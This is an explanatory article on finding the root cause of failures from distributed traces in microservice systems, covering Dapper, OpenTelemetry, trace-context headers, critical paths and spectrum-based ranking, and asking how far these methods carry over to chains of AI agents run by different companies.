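# Root-cause analysis from distributed traces in microservice systems, and how far it carries over to chains of AI agents

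## Microservices, traces and agent chains

In large web systems, root-cause analysis is the search for the fault behind a failure. Most such systems now consist of microservices, which are small programs that run separately, each do one job within a larger application, and call one another over a network. In an online shop, one microservice might keep the shopping carts, another convert currencies and another charge the customer's card. Older designs put all these jobs in a single program. According to Pham (2026), in *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems*, the main reason for splitting up the program is that separate teams can then release and scale their parts independently. The drawback is that a failure in one service can quickly spread to others.

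Microservice systems can be very large. *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) counted 18,500 active services at Meta on one day in December 2022. More than half were machine-learning models that one internal platform had registered as separate services; excluding these and similar anomalies, the count was 7,400. *Complexity at Scale* (Winchester, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found 64,751 microservices at Alibaba in two weeks of data from 2022. These made 97 billion calls to one another while serving 15 billion external requests, or between six and seven calls per request.

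Companies have recently begun to connect AI agents in a similar pattern, with one company's agent passing work to another's. If the final result is wrong, any of the agents may have caused the error. Operators of web systems have spent more than fifteen years building tools to find which service caused a failure. How much of that work carries over depends on whether an outside company's agent supplies what the tools need.

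### How a failure travels

Several later points use the following example. Service A, the front end, receives a user's request and calls services B and C at the same time. C calls D, waits for the answer, and then calls E. A replies to the user once both B and C have replied. The whole request normally takes 200 milliseconds (ms), but today it takes 400.

Write T for the time a service takes to reply and w for the time it spends on its own work. Leaving out the time that messages spend on the network,

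T(C) = w(C) + T(D) + T(E)

T(A) = w(A) + max(T(B), T(C))

The durations of sequential calls add up, while a group of parallel calls takes as long as its slowest call. Suppose C is normally slower than B, and D starts to take 200 ms longer. The reply times of D, C and A then all rise by 200 ms, so three services look slow although only one has changed. The user wouldn't notice a delay in B until B became slower than C. A fault in any of the five services could explain the 400 ms total.

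*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) uses a five-server diagram of the same shape to introduce Google's system for recording requests. It gives three reasons why an engineer cannot find the cause of a slow request from experience alone. Teams add and modify services from week to week, so the engineer may not know which ones took part in the request. Nobody is an expert on the internals of every service. Many applications also share the same services, so one application may be slow because of traffic from another.

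Errors travel along the same paths as delays, and they can change form on the way. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, had an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025, for example. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, it began at 11:48 pm, when the internet address record for DynamoDB, a database service, became empty in one region, so programs that needed the database could no longer find it. Some customers could not sign in to their accounts. Over the following hours, people phoning call centres that ran on Amazon's software heard busy tones or silence. Customers who tried to start new virtual servers received the error "insufficient capacity". An engineer who saw only that message would have looked for a hardware shortage, but the physical machines were there. The program that manages them offers customers only machines on which it holds a current lease,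 and it renews these short-term leases through a check that depends on DynamoDB.

AWS restored the address record by 2:25 am, but server launches did not return to normal until 1:50 pm. So many leases had lapsed that the management program could not renew them before they timed out again. The root cause is the fault whose removal would have prevented the failure, but repairing it afterwards does not always end the failure.

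Pham defines a failure as a service's inability to do its job, a fault as the cause of the failure, and an anomaly as an observable symptom, such as a jump in the error rate. Investigators start from anomalies and have to work back to the fault.

### Metrics, logs and traces

They work from telemetry, the data that a running system emits about itself. Programs emit telemetry only if developers have added code to do so, which engineers call instrumenting the program. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a widely used open project for such code, divides telemetry into metrics, logs and traces.

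Metrics are numbers tracked over time, such as requests per second, processor use or the share of calls that end in an error. In the example, a metric of A's average reply time would show the rise from 200 to 400 ms and the minute it happened, but not which service caused it.

Logs are timestamped text entries. One of Pham's samples, from a shipping service, records that the system had killed a process for running out of memory. A detail like that can end an investigation at once. But an engineer reading a log entry often cannot tell which user's request it belonged to or which service made the call.

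Traces supply that link. A span is the record of one unit of work, with a start time, an end time, an identifier and the identifier of the span that caused it. A trace is all the spans that one request produced, joined into a tree. In the example, A is at the root, B and C are below it, and D and E are below C, so an engineer can see which service was waiting for which, and for how long. For the spans to be joined, each service has to pass the request's identifiers, called the trace context, with every call it makes. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) sets a standard format for them on the web. Pham notes that this usually means modifying the services' source code, which is laborious, but a company can require it across its own services.

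### Agents and agent chains

A language model without tools can only recommend actions. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) writes that the model suggests a list of steps and "you become its hands". An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose steps and carries them out itself. The model chooses a step, the program calls a tool such as a calendar or a payment system, and the model receives the result and chooses the next step. This repeats until the task is finished.

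The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for how an agent calls tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for how one agent hands a task to another, including an agent that a different company built and runs. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei already uses A2A between the assistant on its phones and the agents inside apps, and describes other uses in finance and supply chains.

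An agent chain is a task that passes from one agent to another, and a hop is one agent's part in that task, from receiving a request to returning a reply. Many hops are opaque, meaning that the agent's owner shares the reply but no record of what happened inside. A2A's designers treated opaque hops as the normal case. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that the calling side receives a description of the other agent, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

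The running example for agents is a travel booking that involves a customer and two vendors. (Vendors B and C have nothing to do with services B and C above.)

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer's coordinating agent | Asks vendor B's travel agent to plan a trip |
| 2 | Vendor B's travel agent | Asks vendor C's fare agent for fares |
| 3 | Vendor C's fare agent | Returns fares for the wrong month |
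| 4 | Vendor B's travel agent | Builds an itinerary on those fares |
| 5 | Customer's checking agent | Approves the itinerary |
| 6 | Customer's coordinating agent | Books it |

Every reply in the chain carries a success code, as expected. A2A has a state called "completed", and in the sample program that Ghumare reproduces, the answering agent's own code sets this state as soon as it has a result to return. The fare agent did have a result. No hop was slow or returned an error, so the metrics that exposed the problem in the services example would look normal here. The fault is in the content of a reply, and seeing it requires someone who knows what the content should have been.

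The customer also cannot easily tell where the mistake came from. The failure began at step 3, but the same itinerary would have resulted if vendor B's agent had asked for the wrong month at step 2. Only the message between the two vendors distinguishes these cases, and the customer neither sent nor received it.

### Where, why and who

After a failure, people may want to know where it began, why it began there, or who is accountable for it. These questions have different answers and need different evidence, but writers on the subject often conflate them. *Agentic Memory Enhanced Recursive Reasoning for Root Cause Localization in Microservices* (2026) describes the task as identifying the components "responsible for system anomalies", where "responsible" can only mean that the components caused the anomalies. *Adaptive Root Cause Localization for Microservice Systems with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought*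 (2025) lists "determining responsibilities" among the root-cause tasks of an earlier tool, alongside predicting causes and gathering evidence. Pham defines root-cause analysis as finding out why a failure occurred. However, the output mostly concerns where the failure began, since it is a service, or at a finer level a particular metric or log entry, which operators can then use to identify the underlying cause.

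Fault localization is the search for where a failure started. In the AWS outage, this took engineers 50 minutes. By 12:38 am they had identified the database's address records as the source, and by 1:15 am they had made temporary fixes that let some internal services reconnect.

The record was empty because of a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order. One AWS program writes plans that list the addresses for each service, and several independent copies of a second program put those plans into effect. One copy had fallen far behind. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but that was no longer true by the time it reached DynamoDB's record, and it replaced a recent plan with an old one. Another copy was deleting old plans at the same moment and deleted this one, which removed all the addresses from the record. Knowing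 where the fault was had been enough to start repairs, but AWS had to know about the race to prevent a recurrence. It switched off the automation worldwide until it could fix the race.

AWS ended its account with an apology to its customers. What a company owes after a failure depends on its contracts, its promises, and who had a duty to check. In the travel example, everyone might agree that the failure began with vendor C's agent, perhaps because it misread a date. Vendor C could still argue that vendor B passed on the fares without checking them, and both could point out that the customer's own agent approved the itinerary. A court might accept all the technical facts and still divide the loss among all three. Telemetry can be evidence in such a dispute but cannot settle it. The subject here is where failures begin and why, so responsibility comes up only where it affects what records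 a company will share.

### Determinism and stable behaviour

A common doubt about applying any of this to AI agents is that they are unpredictable. The doubt mixes two properties. A program is strictly deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. Its behaviour is stable if the same input keeps producing outputs from the same distribution, so that single results vary but the pattern of results does not. In symbols,

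Y = f(X, U)

where Y is the output or the delay, X is the input, and U stands for everything random or unrecorded that also has an effect. The rule f, together with the distribution of U, is the component's mechanism. Strict determinism means that U makes no difference. Stability allows U to make a large difference, provided that the mechanism stays as it was.

Microservices are not strictly deterministic. Their delays depend on load, and Winchester and colleagues found that the number of calls at Alibaba rose by 80% on average from the quietest to the busiest time of day. They also found that run-time dependencies between services can differ from those on a static map of the system. At Meta, which services handle a request depends partly on whether the data is already in a cache. Sigelman and colleagues remark that unusual behaviour is often difficult or impossible to reproduce. The AWS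 race condition is a good example, because it needed an unlikely coincidence of timing.

Huye and colleagues analysed 6.5 million traces from a single day and found that whole request paths were highly variable, but individual services behaved more regularly. A service's name and the kind of call it had received predicted, in at least half of its executions, which other services it would call. They did not predict how many calls it would make.

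Most methods for finding faults need only this sort of regularity, because they compare measurements from the period of the failure with a baseline from normal operation. The simplest version, which Pham describes, flags any value more than three standard deviations above the normal mean. If A's reply times have a mean of 200 ms and a standard deviation of 20 ms, the threshold is 260 ms, and today's 400 ms is well above it. This works even though reply times vary from request to request. The comparison becomes unreliable if the baseline was recorded under different conditions, such as in the small hours when the failure came at the evening peak, or before a team rewrote the service.

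Someone who draws a conclusion from one rerun of a failed task is assuming that the system behaves deterministically. With many reruns, the conclusion depends on the proportion that fail, so the failure rate only has to be stable.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an agent may answer the same request differently each time. That alone does not rule out either approach, although varied written answers are harder to compare than delays. A more serious problem is that the pattern may not hold from one week to the next, because a vendor can replace the model behind its agent or rewrite the agent's instructions at any time. A customer who receives only a description, a task identifier and a state may have no direct way of noticing the change.

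## How a request is recorded across many services

Spans come from code inside each service, and the main difficulty is getting that code into every service. Google had used Dapper to do this for more than two years when Sigelman and colleagues described the system in 2010. They wanted Dapper to cover every service, because traces lose much of their value if even small parts of the system are missing. It also had to run all the time, because unusual failures are often hard to reproduce. And it could not rely on thousands of programmers to add tracing code, because some would forget or make mistakes.

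Dapper labels every record to show which request it belongs to. Some earlier systems used statistics to infer which messages belonged to the same request. They needed no labelling code, but they required more data to be accurate.

### Trace ids, span ids and parent ids

Suppose today's slow request reaches service A in the services example. Dapper gives the request a trace id, which every span in the trace shares, and gives A's work a span id. When A calls C, that call gets its own span id and records A's span id as its parent id. A's span is the root span because it has no parent. The ids are 64-bit integers, so two requests are very unlikely to get the same one.

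The five services would produce records like these, listed in the order the spans end. The identifiers are shortened, times are measured from the arrival of the request, and network time is left out.

| Trace id | Span id | Parent id | Service | Start (ms) | End (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9001 | 24 | 11 | B | 10 | 70 |
| 9001 | 52 | 37 | D | 20 | 290 |
| 9001 | 68 | 37 | E | 300 | 380 |
| 9001 | 37 | 11 | C | 10 | 390 |
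| 9001 | 11 | none | A | 0 | 400 |

To rebuild the tree, a program gathers every record with trace id 9001. A's record has no parent id, so it goes at the top. B and C have A's span id, 11, as their parent id, so they go below A. D and E have C's span id, 37, as their parent id, so they go below C.

```
A   0–400
├── B   10–70
└── C   10–390
    ├── D   20–290
    └── E   300–380
```

The times show the order of the calls and how long each service worked. B and C overlap, so A called them in parallel, while E starts only after D has ended. C took 380 ms, but it spent 350 ms waiting for D and E and 30 ms on its own work. D took 270 ms. Earlier traces show that D normally takes 70 ms, so it accounts for the extra 200 ms.

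In practice the times come from different machines, whose clocks disagree slightly. Dapper handles this by recording each call at both ends. A caller always sends its request before the other service receives it, and gets the reply after the other service sends it. If A's clock shows the call to C going out at 10 ms and the reply arriving at 390 ms, C's work must fall between those two times, whatever C's clock showed.

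### How the identifiers travel

To record the right parent, C has to receive A's identifiers and keep them until it makes its own calls. Engineers call this context propagation, and Dapper does it in three places.

Inside a program, the identifiers are kept in thread-local storage, which is memory that belongs to a single thread, or line of execution. A busy service runs many threads at once, each working on a different request, and separate storage keeps their identifiers from getting mixed up.

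Sometimes a program defers a task by wrapping it in a callback, a piece of code to run later. The next free thread runs it, but that thread may have just finished a different request, so its own storage may not hold the right trace context. Most Google developers used the same library to schedule callbacks, and Dapper's engineers changed it so that each callback keeps a copy of its creator's context. The thread that runs the callback takes on that context.

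Nearly all of Google's services communicated through one system for remote procedure calls (RPCs), which let a program ask another machine to run a function and wait for the result. Dapper's engineers added code to this system that creates a span for every call and sends the trace id and span id to the receiving machine with the call. When C calls D, the RPC library finds C's context in thread-local storage and passes it on, so C's programmers don't have to write any code to do this. The core tracing code was less than 1,000 lines in C++ and less than 800 in Java.

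### Collecting the spans

Each service writes its spans to a log file on its own machine. A background program passes them to Dapper's collection system, which stores them in a central database with one row per trace and one column per span. The median delay from service to database was under 15 seconds. About three-quarters of the time, 98% of the data arrived within two minutes, but the rest of the time this could take many hours. During an outage, engineers could skip the database and fetch fresh traces directly from the machines.

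Sigelman and colleagues rejected a simpler design, in which each service would return its spans to the caller inside its reply, partly because of size. A span took up 426 bytes on average, and many of Google's traces had thousands of spans. Replies were often smaller than ten kilobytes, and a thousand spans would have added more than 400 kilobytes. The design would also have missed some work, because many services reply before everything they called has finished.

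### Overhead and sampling

Creating and destroying a root span took 204 nanoseconds on average, about a millionth of the 200 ms that the example request normally takes. Writing spans to disk takes much longer, and the delay is noticeable on a busy service. When Google recorded every request on a web-search cluster, average latency rose by 16.3%. Recording half of the requests added 9.4%, and recording one in 16 added 2.1%. When one in 1,024 was recorded, measured latency fell by 0.2%. The experimental error was 2.5%, so the last two results are indistinguishable from no effect.

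The first production version of Dapper therefore recorded an average of one request in 1,024 and ignored the rest. Sigelman and colleagues considered this acceptable because, in a busy service, a notable pattern that occurs once will occur thousands of times. The probability of recording at least one of k occurrences, when each request has a probability s of being recorded, is

P = 1 − (1 − s)^k

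If each request has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being traced, a problem that affects 10 requests has about a 1% chance of appearing in at least one trace. The chance rises to 62% for 1,000 affected requests and 99% for 5,000.

The argument fails for services with little traffic. Dapper's engineers were replacing the fixed rate with a target number of traces per unit of time, so that quiet services would record a larger share of their requests. A service with dozens of requests per second could record them all. Sampling is also unlikely to help someone with a question about one particular request. If the travel chain recorded one booking in 1,024, it would almost certainly have no trace of the booking that went wrong. But a chain that handles a few bookings a minute doesn't need to sample so sparsely.

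Dapper sampled a second time during collection to limit how much it stored. It converted each span's trace id to a number between 0 and 1 and kept the span if the number was below a set value. All spans in a trace share an id, so Dapper kept or dropped each trace whole.

Both of these choices ignore what happened to the request. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* calls a decision made as early as possible head sampling, and warns that it cannot by itself guarantee that traces containing errors are kept. In tail sampling, a program waits for all or most of a trace before deciding, so it can keep every trace with an error or a long delay. The system has to hold all the spans in the meantime, which can take dozens or even hundreds of machines. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (Wu, Yu and Lyu, 2025) keeps every trace but drops the less useful spans, which it identifies by analysing the services' source code. In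 two open-source applications, this made traces 81.2% smaller and kept 98.1% of the faulty spans.

### Why Dapper reached almost every service

Sigelman and colleagues estimated that nearly every production process at Google could produce traces. Google owned all the services, and its programmers built them on the same few libraries, so changing those libraries was enough. Older programs only had to be recompiled. Of several thousand applications, 40 in C++ and 33 in Java needed their programmers to pass the context by hand, usually because they scheduled work in a non-standard way. A very small number communicated in other ways and had no tracing. Teams could switch tracing off, but the Dapper group audited for this, and tracing had so far always been turned back on after measurements showed that the overhead was immaterial.

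A single owner does not guarantee such coverage. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the services behind a major short-video platform and found that, in a July 2025 snapshot, 673 of 1,133 lost the context of a request in at least one place. This company's shared libraries also passed the context along automatically, but only on paths they supported. Where a programmer had built a custom queue or callback, it passed on the task without the context. The request still succeeded and the usual tests passed, so the break went unnoticed. In the records, the next call looked like the start of a new request.

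These breaks are hard to tell from normal behaviour, because a scheduled maintenance job also starts its own trace, as it should. Dang and colleagues inspected 1,088 calls that had no visible parent. Only 15.6% belonged to a request that had lost its context, while 53.3% were unrelated to a user's request or separate on purpose. Engineers also cannot fix the problem by copying the context everywhere, because the context at this company includes deadlines, and a delayed retry should not inherit a deadline that has already passed. Across 20 repairs, the median repair took an engineer 90 minutes before review and release. Dang and colleagues built a system of AI coding agents to make the repairs instead, and over 112 days the share of calls with a break fell from 20.12% to 8.55%.

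The contrast with Google is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Sigelman and colleagues counted only the programs they knew needed help, and they pointed out that a process producing no traces is invisible to Dapper, whereas Dang and colleagues searched for lost context. But Sigelman and colleagues also thought Google's software was unusually uniform, and gave that uniformity part of the credit. The companies in an agent chain have no common owner and need not share any libraries.

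### Queues, batches and contents

Dapper was more useful for investigating slowness than for discovering faults. A team that rebuilt part of Google's ad review system estimated that trace data had helped it cut delays by a factor of about a hundred. However, Sigelman and colleagues cautioned that Dapper shows which part of a system is slow but not always why.

One reason is queueing. D's span might last 270 ms because D's own code had become slower, or because another application had sent D a flood of requests and this one had to wait. The trace would look the same either way. Developers can add the queue length to the span as a note, which Dapper calls an annotation, but they have to set this up before the problem occurs.

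Batching causes a different error. A storage service may collect several requests and write them to disk together. Dapper gives each span a single trace id, so its traces attribute the whole write to only one of the requests. In newer systems, a span can also have links, which OpenTelemetry's *Traces* defines as optional connections to one or more other spans. A batch write could link to every request it served, if a programmer adds the links.

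For agents, the biggest gap in Dapper's records is message content. Dapper stored the name of the function that one service called on another, but not the data sent or returned. Although Sigelman and colleagues knew this data might explain some problems, they left it out because it could include information that Google's own engineers had no right to see. A Dapper-style trace of the travel booking would therefore show the call from vendor B's agent to vendor C's, but not the wrong month.

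Developers could choose to add content through annotations, and 70% of Dapper's spans had at least one annotation of some kind. OpenTelemetry's spans have a similar feature called attributes, which can hold, for instance, the IDs of a user and an item the user put in a shopping cart. Vendor C could record the month it searched in the same way, but it decides whether to do so and who can read the record.

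### From Dapper to OpenTelemetry

*CrossTrace* (2025) lists Zipkin, Jaeger, OpenTracing and OpenCensus among the open-source tracing projects that followed Dapper. Companies that sold monitoring tools also had their own formats. According to OpenTelemetry, a customer who wanted to change suppliers had to replace the old supplier's code in its programs with the new one's. OpenTracing and OpenCensus were attempts at a common standard, and in May 2019 they merged to form OpenTelemetry. It provides libraries that produce traces, metrics and logs in one format, and a program called the Collector that receives and forwards them. A company can instrument its services once and send the data to whichever analysis tool it likes.

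OpenTelemetry is now the usual choice. It belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which gave it "graduated" status, its top level of maturity, in May 2026. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) reports over 12,000 contributors from more than 2,800 companies. Among CNCF's more than 240 open-source projects, only Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, is developing faster. Programmers and automated systems downloaded OpenTelemetry's main JavaScript package more than 1.36 billion times in a year, though this doesn't show how many users it has, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Companies that rely on OpenTelemetry include Alibaba, Anthropic and Bloomberg.

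Adding the code has also become easier. On 30 October 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of a tool that captures traces and metrics from running Linux programs without changes to their source code. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small monitoring programs run inside the operating system. The tool removes much of the labour that Pham describes, but only for someone who controls the machine, so a customer cannot install it on a vendor's servers.

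### The traceparent header

At Google, the trace context travelled inside the company's own RPC system. Services from different makers need an agreed place to put it. On the web that place is an HTTP header, a labelled line that accompanies a request. W3C, the body that sets web standards, named this header traceparent, and OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* confirms that OpenTelemetry uses it by default. One of W3C's examples is

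```
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The value has four fields with hyphens between them, written in hexadecimal, a notation in which each digit stands for four bits.

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| version | 00 | The version of the format |
| trace-id | 4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736 | The whole trace; 128 bits, twice the length of Dapper's |
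| parent-id | 00f067aa0ba902b7 | The caller's span; 64 bits |
| trace-flags | 01 | Eight on-off settings, of which version 00 uses one, "sampled" |

A service that takes part in the trace keeps the trace-id and replaces the parent-id with the id of its own current span before calling another service. If A sent the header above to C, 00f067aa0ba902b7 would be A's span id. C would record that id as its span's parent and send D a header with the same trace-id and C's span id. A service that records nothing can pass the header on unchanged. If C did this, D's span would have A's span as its parent, and the tree would stay connected but omit C.

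A second header, tracestate, holds up to 32 entries in which tracing products can store information in their own formats. W3C forbids personal information in either header.

The "sampled" flag is on in the example, which means the caller may have recorded its part of the trace. W3C recommends that the next service respect the flag, so that the caller can later follow the whole request. This can't be a strict rule, because the next service may have too much traffic to record everything, and a malicious caller could turn the flag on for every request to run up the other side's costs. A service may even discard the header and start a new trace, which is mainly an issue when a request passes from one company to another.

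The header contains nothing about the work itself. The spans stay with whoever produced them, so two companies that follow the standard will have matching identifiers on their spans but will not see each other's spans unless they agree to share them.

### Sampling at different rates

Even inside one company, services may want to sample at different rates. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a front end that records every request, a storage service that records one in 10 and a cache that records one in 1,000. If each chose at random, only one trace in 10,000 would be complete. OpenTelemetry's solution is to have them all base the choice on the trace-id. Let R be the last 56 bits of the trace-id, read as a number. A service that wants to keep a share p of all traces sets a threshold

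T = (1 − p) × 2^56

and records its span if R ≥ T. The threshold is 0 for the front end, 0.9 × 2^56 for storage and 0.999 × 2^56 for the cache. R is the same at every service, so any trace that passes the cache's threshold passes the other two as well, and one trace in 1,000 is complete.

This works only if the last 56 bits are random, which the first version of W3C's standard did not require. A draft of the second version adds a flag to mark them as random. OpenTelemetry's design also records the threshold with each span, so an analyst can tell that a span from the storage service represents about ten requests and one from the cache about a thousand. Nine out of ten traces will have no storage span, even when the request used storage.

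## Finding the faulty service from traces

An engineer can work through one trace by hand, as in the example where D had slowed down. But a busy system may produce thousands of slow requests during a failure, so engineers use programs to search them for the faulty service. These programs usually separate abnormal requests from normal ones, compare the two groups, and rank the services by how strongly their presence is associated with abnormal requests. Engineers then open a few traces that involve the top-ranked service to check whether it is at fault and look for the reason.

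### Separating abnormal requests from normal ones

The usual test is the three-standard-deviation rule. Pham notes that it assumes normal measurements follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. Even if they do, about 1.35 requests in 1,000 will exceed the threshold by chance, or 1,350 a day for a service that handles a million requests daily. *MicroRank* (2021), a method for finding the causes of slow requests, therefore sorts individual traces only after it has detected a latency problem.

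Another method, TraceRCA, tests each call in a request. According to *Failure Diagnosis in Microservice Systems* (2024), a survey of the field, TraceRCA computes the normal mean and standard deviation for each kind of call and counts a trace as abnormal if any call in it deviates too far. It can use measurements other than latency, and it ignores those that hardly changed when the failure began. Testing single calls makes the method more sensitive, because it can detect when a call that runs in parallel with a longer one becomes much slower, even if the reply isn't delayed. But users would not notice such a slowdown, so some of the anomalies it finds will be harmless.

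### The critical path of one slow request

Suppose that another kind of request goes through the same five services in the same order. It also normally takes 200 ms, and today it takes 400. One trace looks like this, with times in milliseconds:

```
A   0–400
├── B   20–60
└── C   20–360
    ├── D   30–90
    └── E   100–350
```

B takes 40 ms, D 60 ms, E 250 ms, C 340 ms and A 400 ms. A and C spend most of their time waiting. Engineers use the critical path to find which work held up the reply. *Distributed Latency Profiling through Critical Path Tracing* (Eaton, Stewart and colleagues) defines it as the set of steps that blocked progress on the response. When several steps run in parallel, only the slowest is on the path.

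*CRISP* (Chabbi, Zhang and Ramanathan, 2021) describes a tool at Uber that finds the path by working backwards through the trace. It starts at 400 ms, when A replied. The last call to return to A was to C, at 360 ms, so the final 40 ms were A's own work. Within C, the last call to return was to E, at 350 ms. C therefore accounts for the 10 ms after that, and E, which made no calls, accounts for the 250 ms before it. The last call to finish before E started was to D, which adds 10 ms to C, 60 ms to D and another 10 ms to C. Back in A, no call returned before C began at 20 ms. B returned at 60 ms, so it is not on the path, and the first 20 ms were A's own work.

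| Service | Whole span today (ms) | Own time on the path today (ms) | Own time on the path normally (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 40 | not on the path | not on the path |
| C | 340 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| E | 250 | 250 | 50 |
| Total | | 400 | 200 |

Chabbi and colleagues call the whole span inclusive time and the service's own part exclusive time. The inclusive times of A, C and E have all risen by 200 ms, but only E's exclusive time has changed, so E accounts for the entire rise. The normal figures are essential because on an ordinary day A and D have the largest shares of the path, at 60 ms each, and nothing is wrong with either.

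The path can leave out a second slow service. If B had taken 300 ms today, it would still have finished before C and stayed off the path. Repairing E would then have cut the request time only to 360 ms, because A would have had to wait for B. Engineers therefore have to recompute the path after fixing a service.

Clock errors can also cause time to be attributed to the wrong service. The traces CRISP reads use each machine's local clock. If D's clock ran 15 ms fast, D would appear to finish at 105 ms, after E had started. The backward walk would treat D and E as parallel calls, skip D, and add D's 60 ms to C. CRISP avoids this by tolerating small overlaps between calls. If a call appears to finish after the service that made it, CRISP trims the excess from the recorded call.

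Eaton and colleagues describe how Google collects critical paths while requests are running. Each service sends its critical path back with its reply, and the caller inserts that path into its own. Dapper's designers had decided against sending spans back with replies, but this system sends only the critical path, and for Google Search only on one request in 1,000. If a caller waited 20 ms and the returned path covers 16 ms, the other 4 ms appear as "unaccounted". A service that returns no path appears as one block of time under its own name. A customer could therefore measure how long an opaque vendor took, but could not divide that time between the vendor and anyone the vendor called.

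Even with a complete path, E may not be at fault, because this request may have waited there in a queue. Eaton and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a service off the path slows one on it, for example by using processor time that both need. If B did this to E, the path would include E's delay but not B. To tell these cases apart, an engineer needs other evidence, such as E's queue length or processor use.

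### Comparing groups of requests

One request may be slow for an unusual reason, so Uber and Google both combine the critical paths of many requests. Eaton and colleagues point out that, in an average path, a component that always adds 5 ms looks the same as one that adds 500 ms to one request in 100, although the two may need quite different fixes. They therefore look at the spread of each component's times as well as the mean.

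They also measured how often two groups seem to differ by chance. The profiles contain thousands of components, so even rare chance differences could produce many false leads. When they compared samples of 1,000 requests chosen in the same way, an average of 0.2 to 0.4 components appeared to differ by more than 5 ms. Larger samples reduce these false differences, and 10,000 to 100,000 examples may be needed to find where a small slowdown began.

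Larger samples do not help if the two groups contain different kinds of request. Eaton and colleagues warn that any large difference then probably comes from the choice of requests. A company can often avoid this problem in its own services by running the old and new versions side by side on similar traffic. An outside customer cannot do this with a vendor's agent unless the vendor has kept the old version.

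### Ranking the services

Critical paths work for delays. Spectrum-based ranking also works for errors, because its only inputs are which services each request used and whether the request was abnormal. The idea comes from software testing, where programmers suspect the lines of code that run often in failed tests and seldom in successful ones. In traces, the suspects are the services used often in abnormal requests and seldom in normal ones.

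Several formulas turn these counts into a score. A common one is Ochiai, which Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, list among the standard choices:

Ochiai = ef / √((ef + nf)(ef + ep))

For a given service, ef is the number of abnormal requests that used it, nf is the number of abnormal requests that did not, and ep is the number of normal requests that used it. The score is the geometric mean of the share of abnormal requests that used the service, ef / (ef + nf), and the share of the service's requests that were abnormal, ef / (ef + ep). A service scores 1 if every abnormal request used it and no normal request did.

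A separate set of 1,000 requests to the example system contains 100 abnormal ones. These requests are more varied. All of them use A, half use C, and C calls E for only some of those.

| Service | ef | nf | ep | Share of abnormal requests that used it | Share of its requests that were abnormal | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 95 | 5 | 105 | 95% | 47.5% | 0.67 |
| C | 95 | 5 | 405 | 95% | 19% | 0.42 |
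| A | 100 | 0 | 900 | 100% | 10% | 0.32 |

A was involved in every abnormal request but ranks last, because it was also involved in every normal one. C and E were involved in the same number of abnormal requests, but E ranks higher because C handled another 300 normal requests without calling E.

The ranking depends entirely on such differences in route, so services that always appear in the same traces get the same score. If E always called a database, for example, the database would tie with E at 0.67, and there would be no way to tell from the counts which was faulty. *Failure Diagnosis in Microservice Systems* describes a later method, TraceRank, that addresses such ties by also checking how closely each service's delays follow those of the front end.

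### What MicroRank and TraceRCA add

Ochiai gives every request the same weight, although some are more useful than others for locating a fault. An abnormal request that used two services narrows the search to those two, whereas one that used 50 hardly narrows it. Common types of request can also distort the result. If 90 of 100 abnormal requests are of one common type, the services it uses get high counts even if a rarer type provides better evidence of the fault's location.

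*MicroRank* corrects for this with PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages. PageRank treats a page as important if other important pages link to it. MicroRank applies it to a network that connects requests with the service instances (running copies of a service) they used. According to the survey, MicroRank gives extra weight to abnormal traces that involve few instances and to rare types of trace. It runs PageRank separately for normal and abnormal traces, uses the results to weight the counts, and puts the weighted counts into a spectrum formula.

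TraceRCA deals with faults that affect only requests that use a particular combination of services. Suppose B and E both lock the same customer record, so a request that uses both gets stuck. In another set of 1,000 requests with 100 abnormal ones, 500 use B, 400 use E, and 100 use both. Of those 100, 90 are abnormal, and no other request that uses B or E is. TraceRCA scores sets of services with the Jaccard index, which in the same notation is

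Jaccard = ef / (ef + nf + ep)

B alone scores 90/510, or 0.18, and E alone scores 90/410, or 0.22, but together they score 90/110, or 0.82. A method that looked at one service at a time would find only weak evidence against either. A large system has too many combinations of services to try them all, so TraceRCA uses FP-Growth, an algorithm that finds groups of items that often occur together.

TraceRCA then has to choose a service from the set. If a service both receives and makes abnormal calls, the method assumes that the problem probably reached it from a service it called. In the critical-path example, C receives a slow call from A and makes a slow call to E. E receives a slow call but makes no slow calls, so it is more likely than C to be the faulty service.

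### From a high rank to a cause

A high rank shows that a service tends to be present when requests go wrong. Engineers still have to look at individual traces, and sometimes collect more detail, to find out why. Eaton and colleagues describe a case at Google where very slow loads of the search home page became more frequent. The increase began with a release that combined hundreds of configuration changes, none of which looked likely to be responsible. Most users noticed nothing, but people with certain devices in one region had long waits.

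A trace of an affected request showed that calls between services were fast and that one service was using far too much processor time. This ruled out the network, the usual cause of slowness confined to one region. The trace did not show which part of the service was busy, and ordinary processor measurements did not help because the affected requests were too rare to stand out. The engineers then compared the critical paths of normal and extremely slow home-page requests, this time with detail from inside each service. The paths differed in a component that makes temporary changes to the home page for particular regions. An automated system had expanded a simple setting into a complicated set of rules, and processing them took seconds on every affected request.

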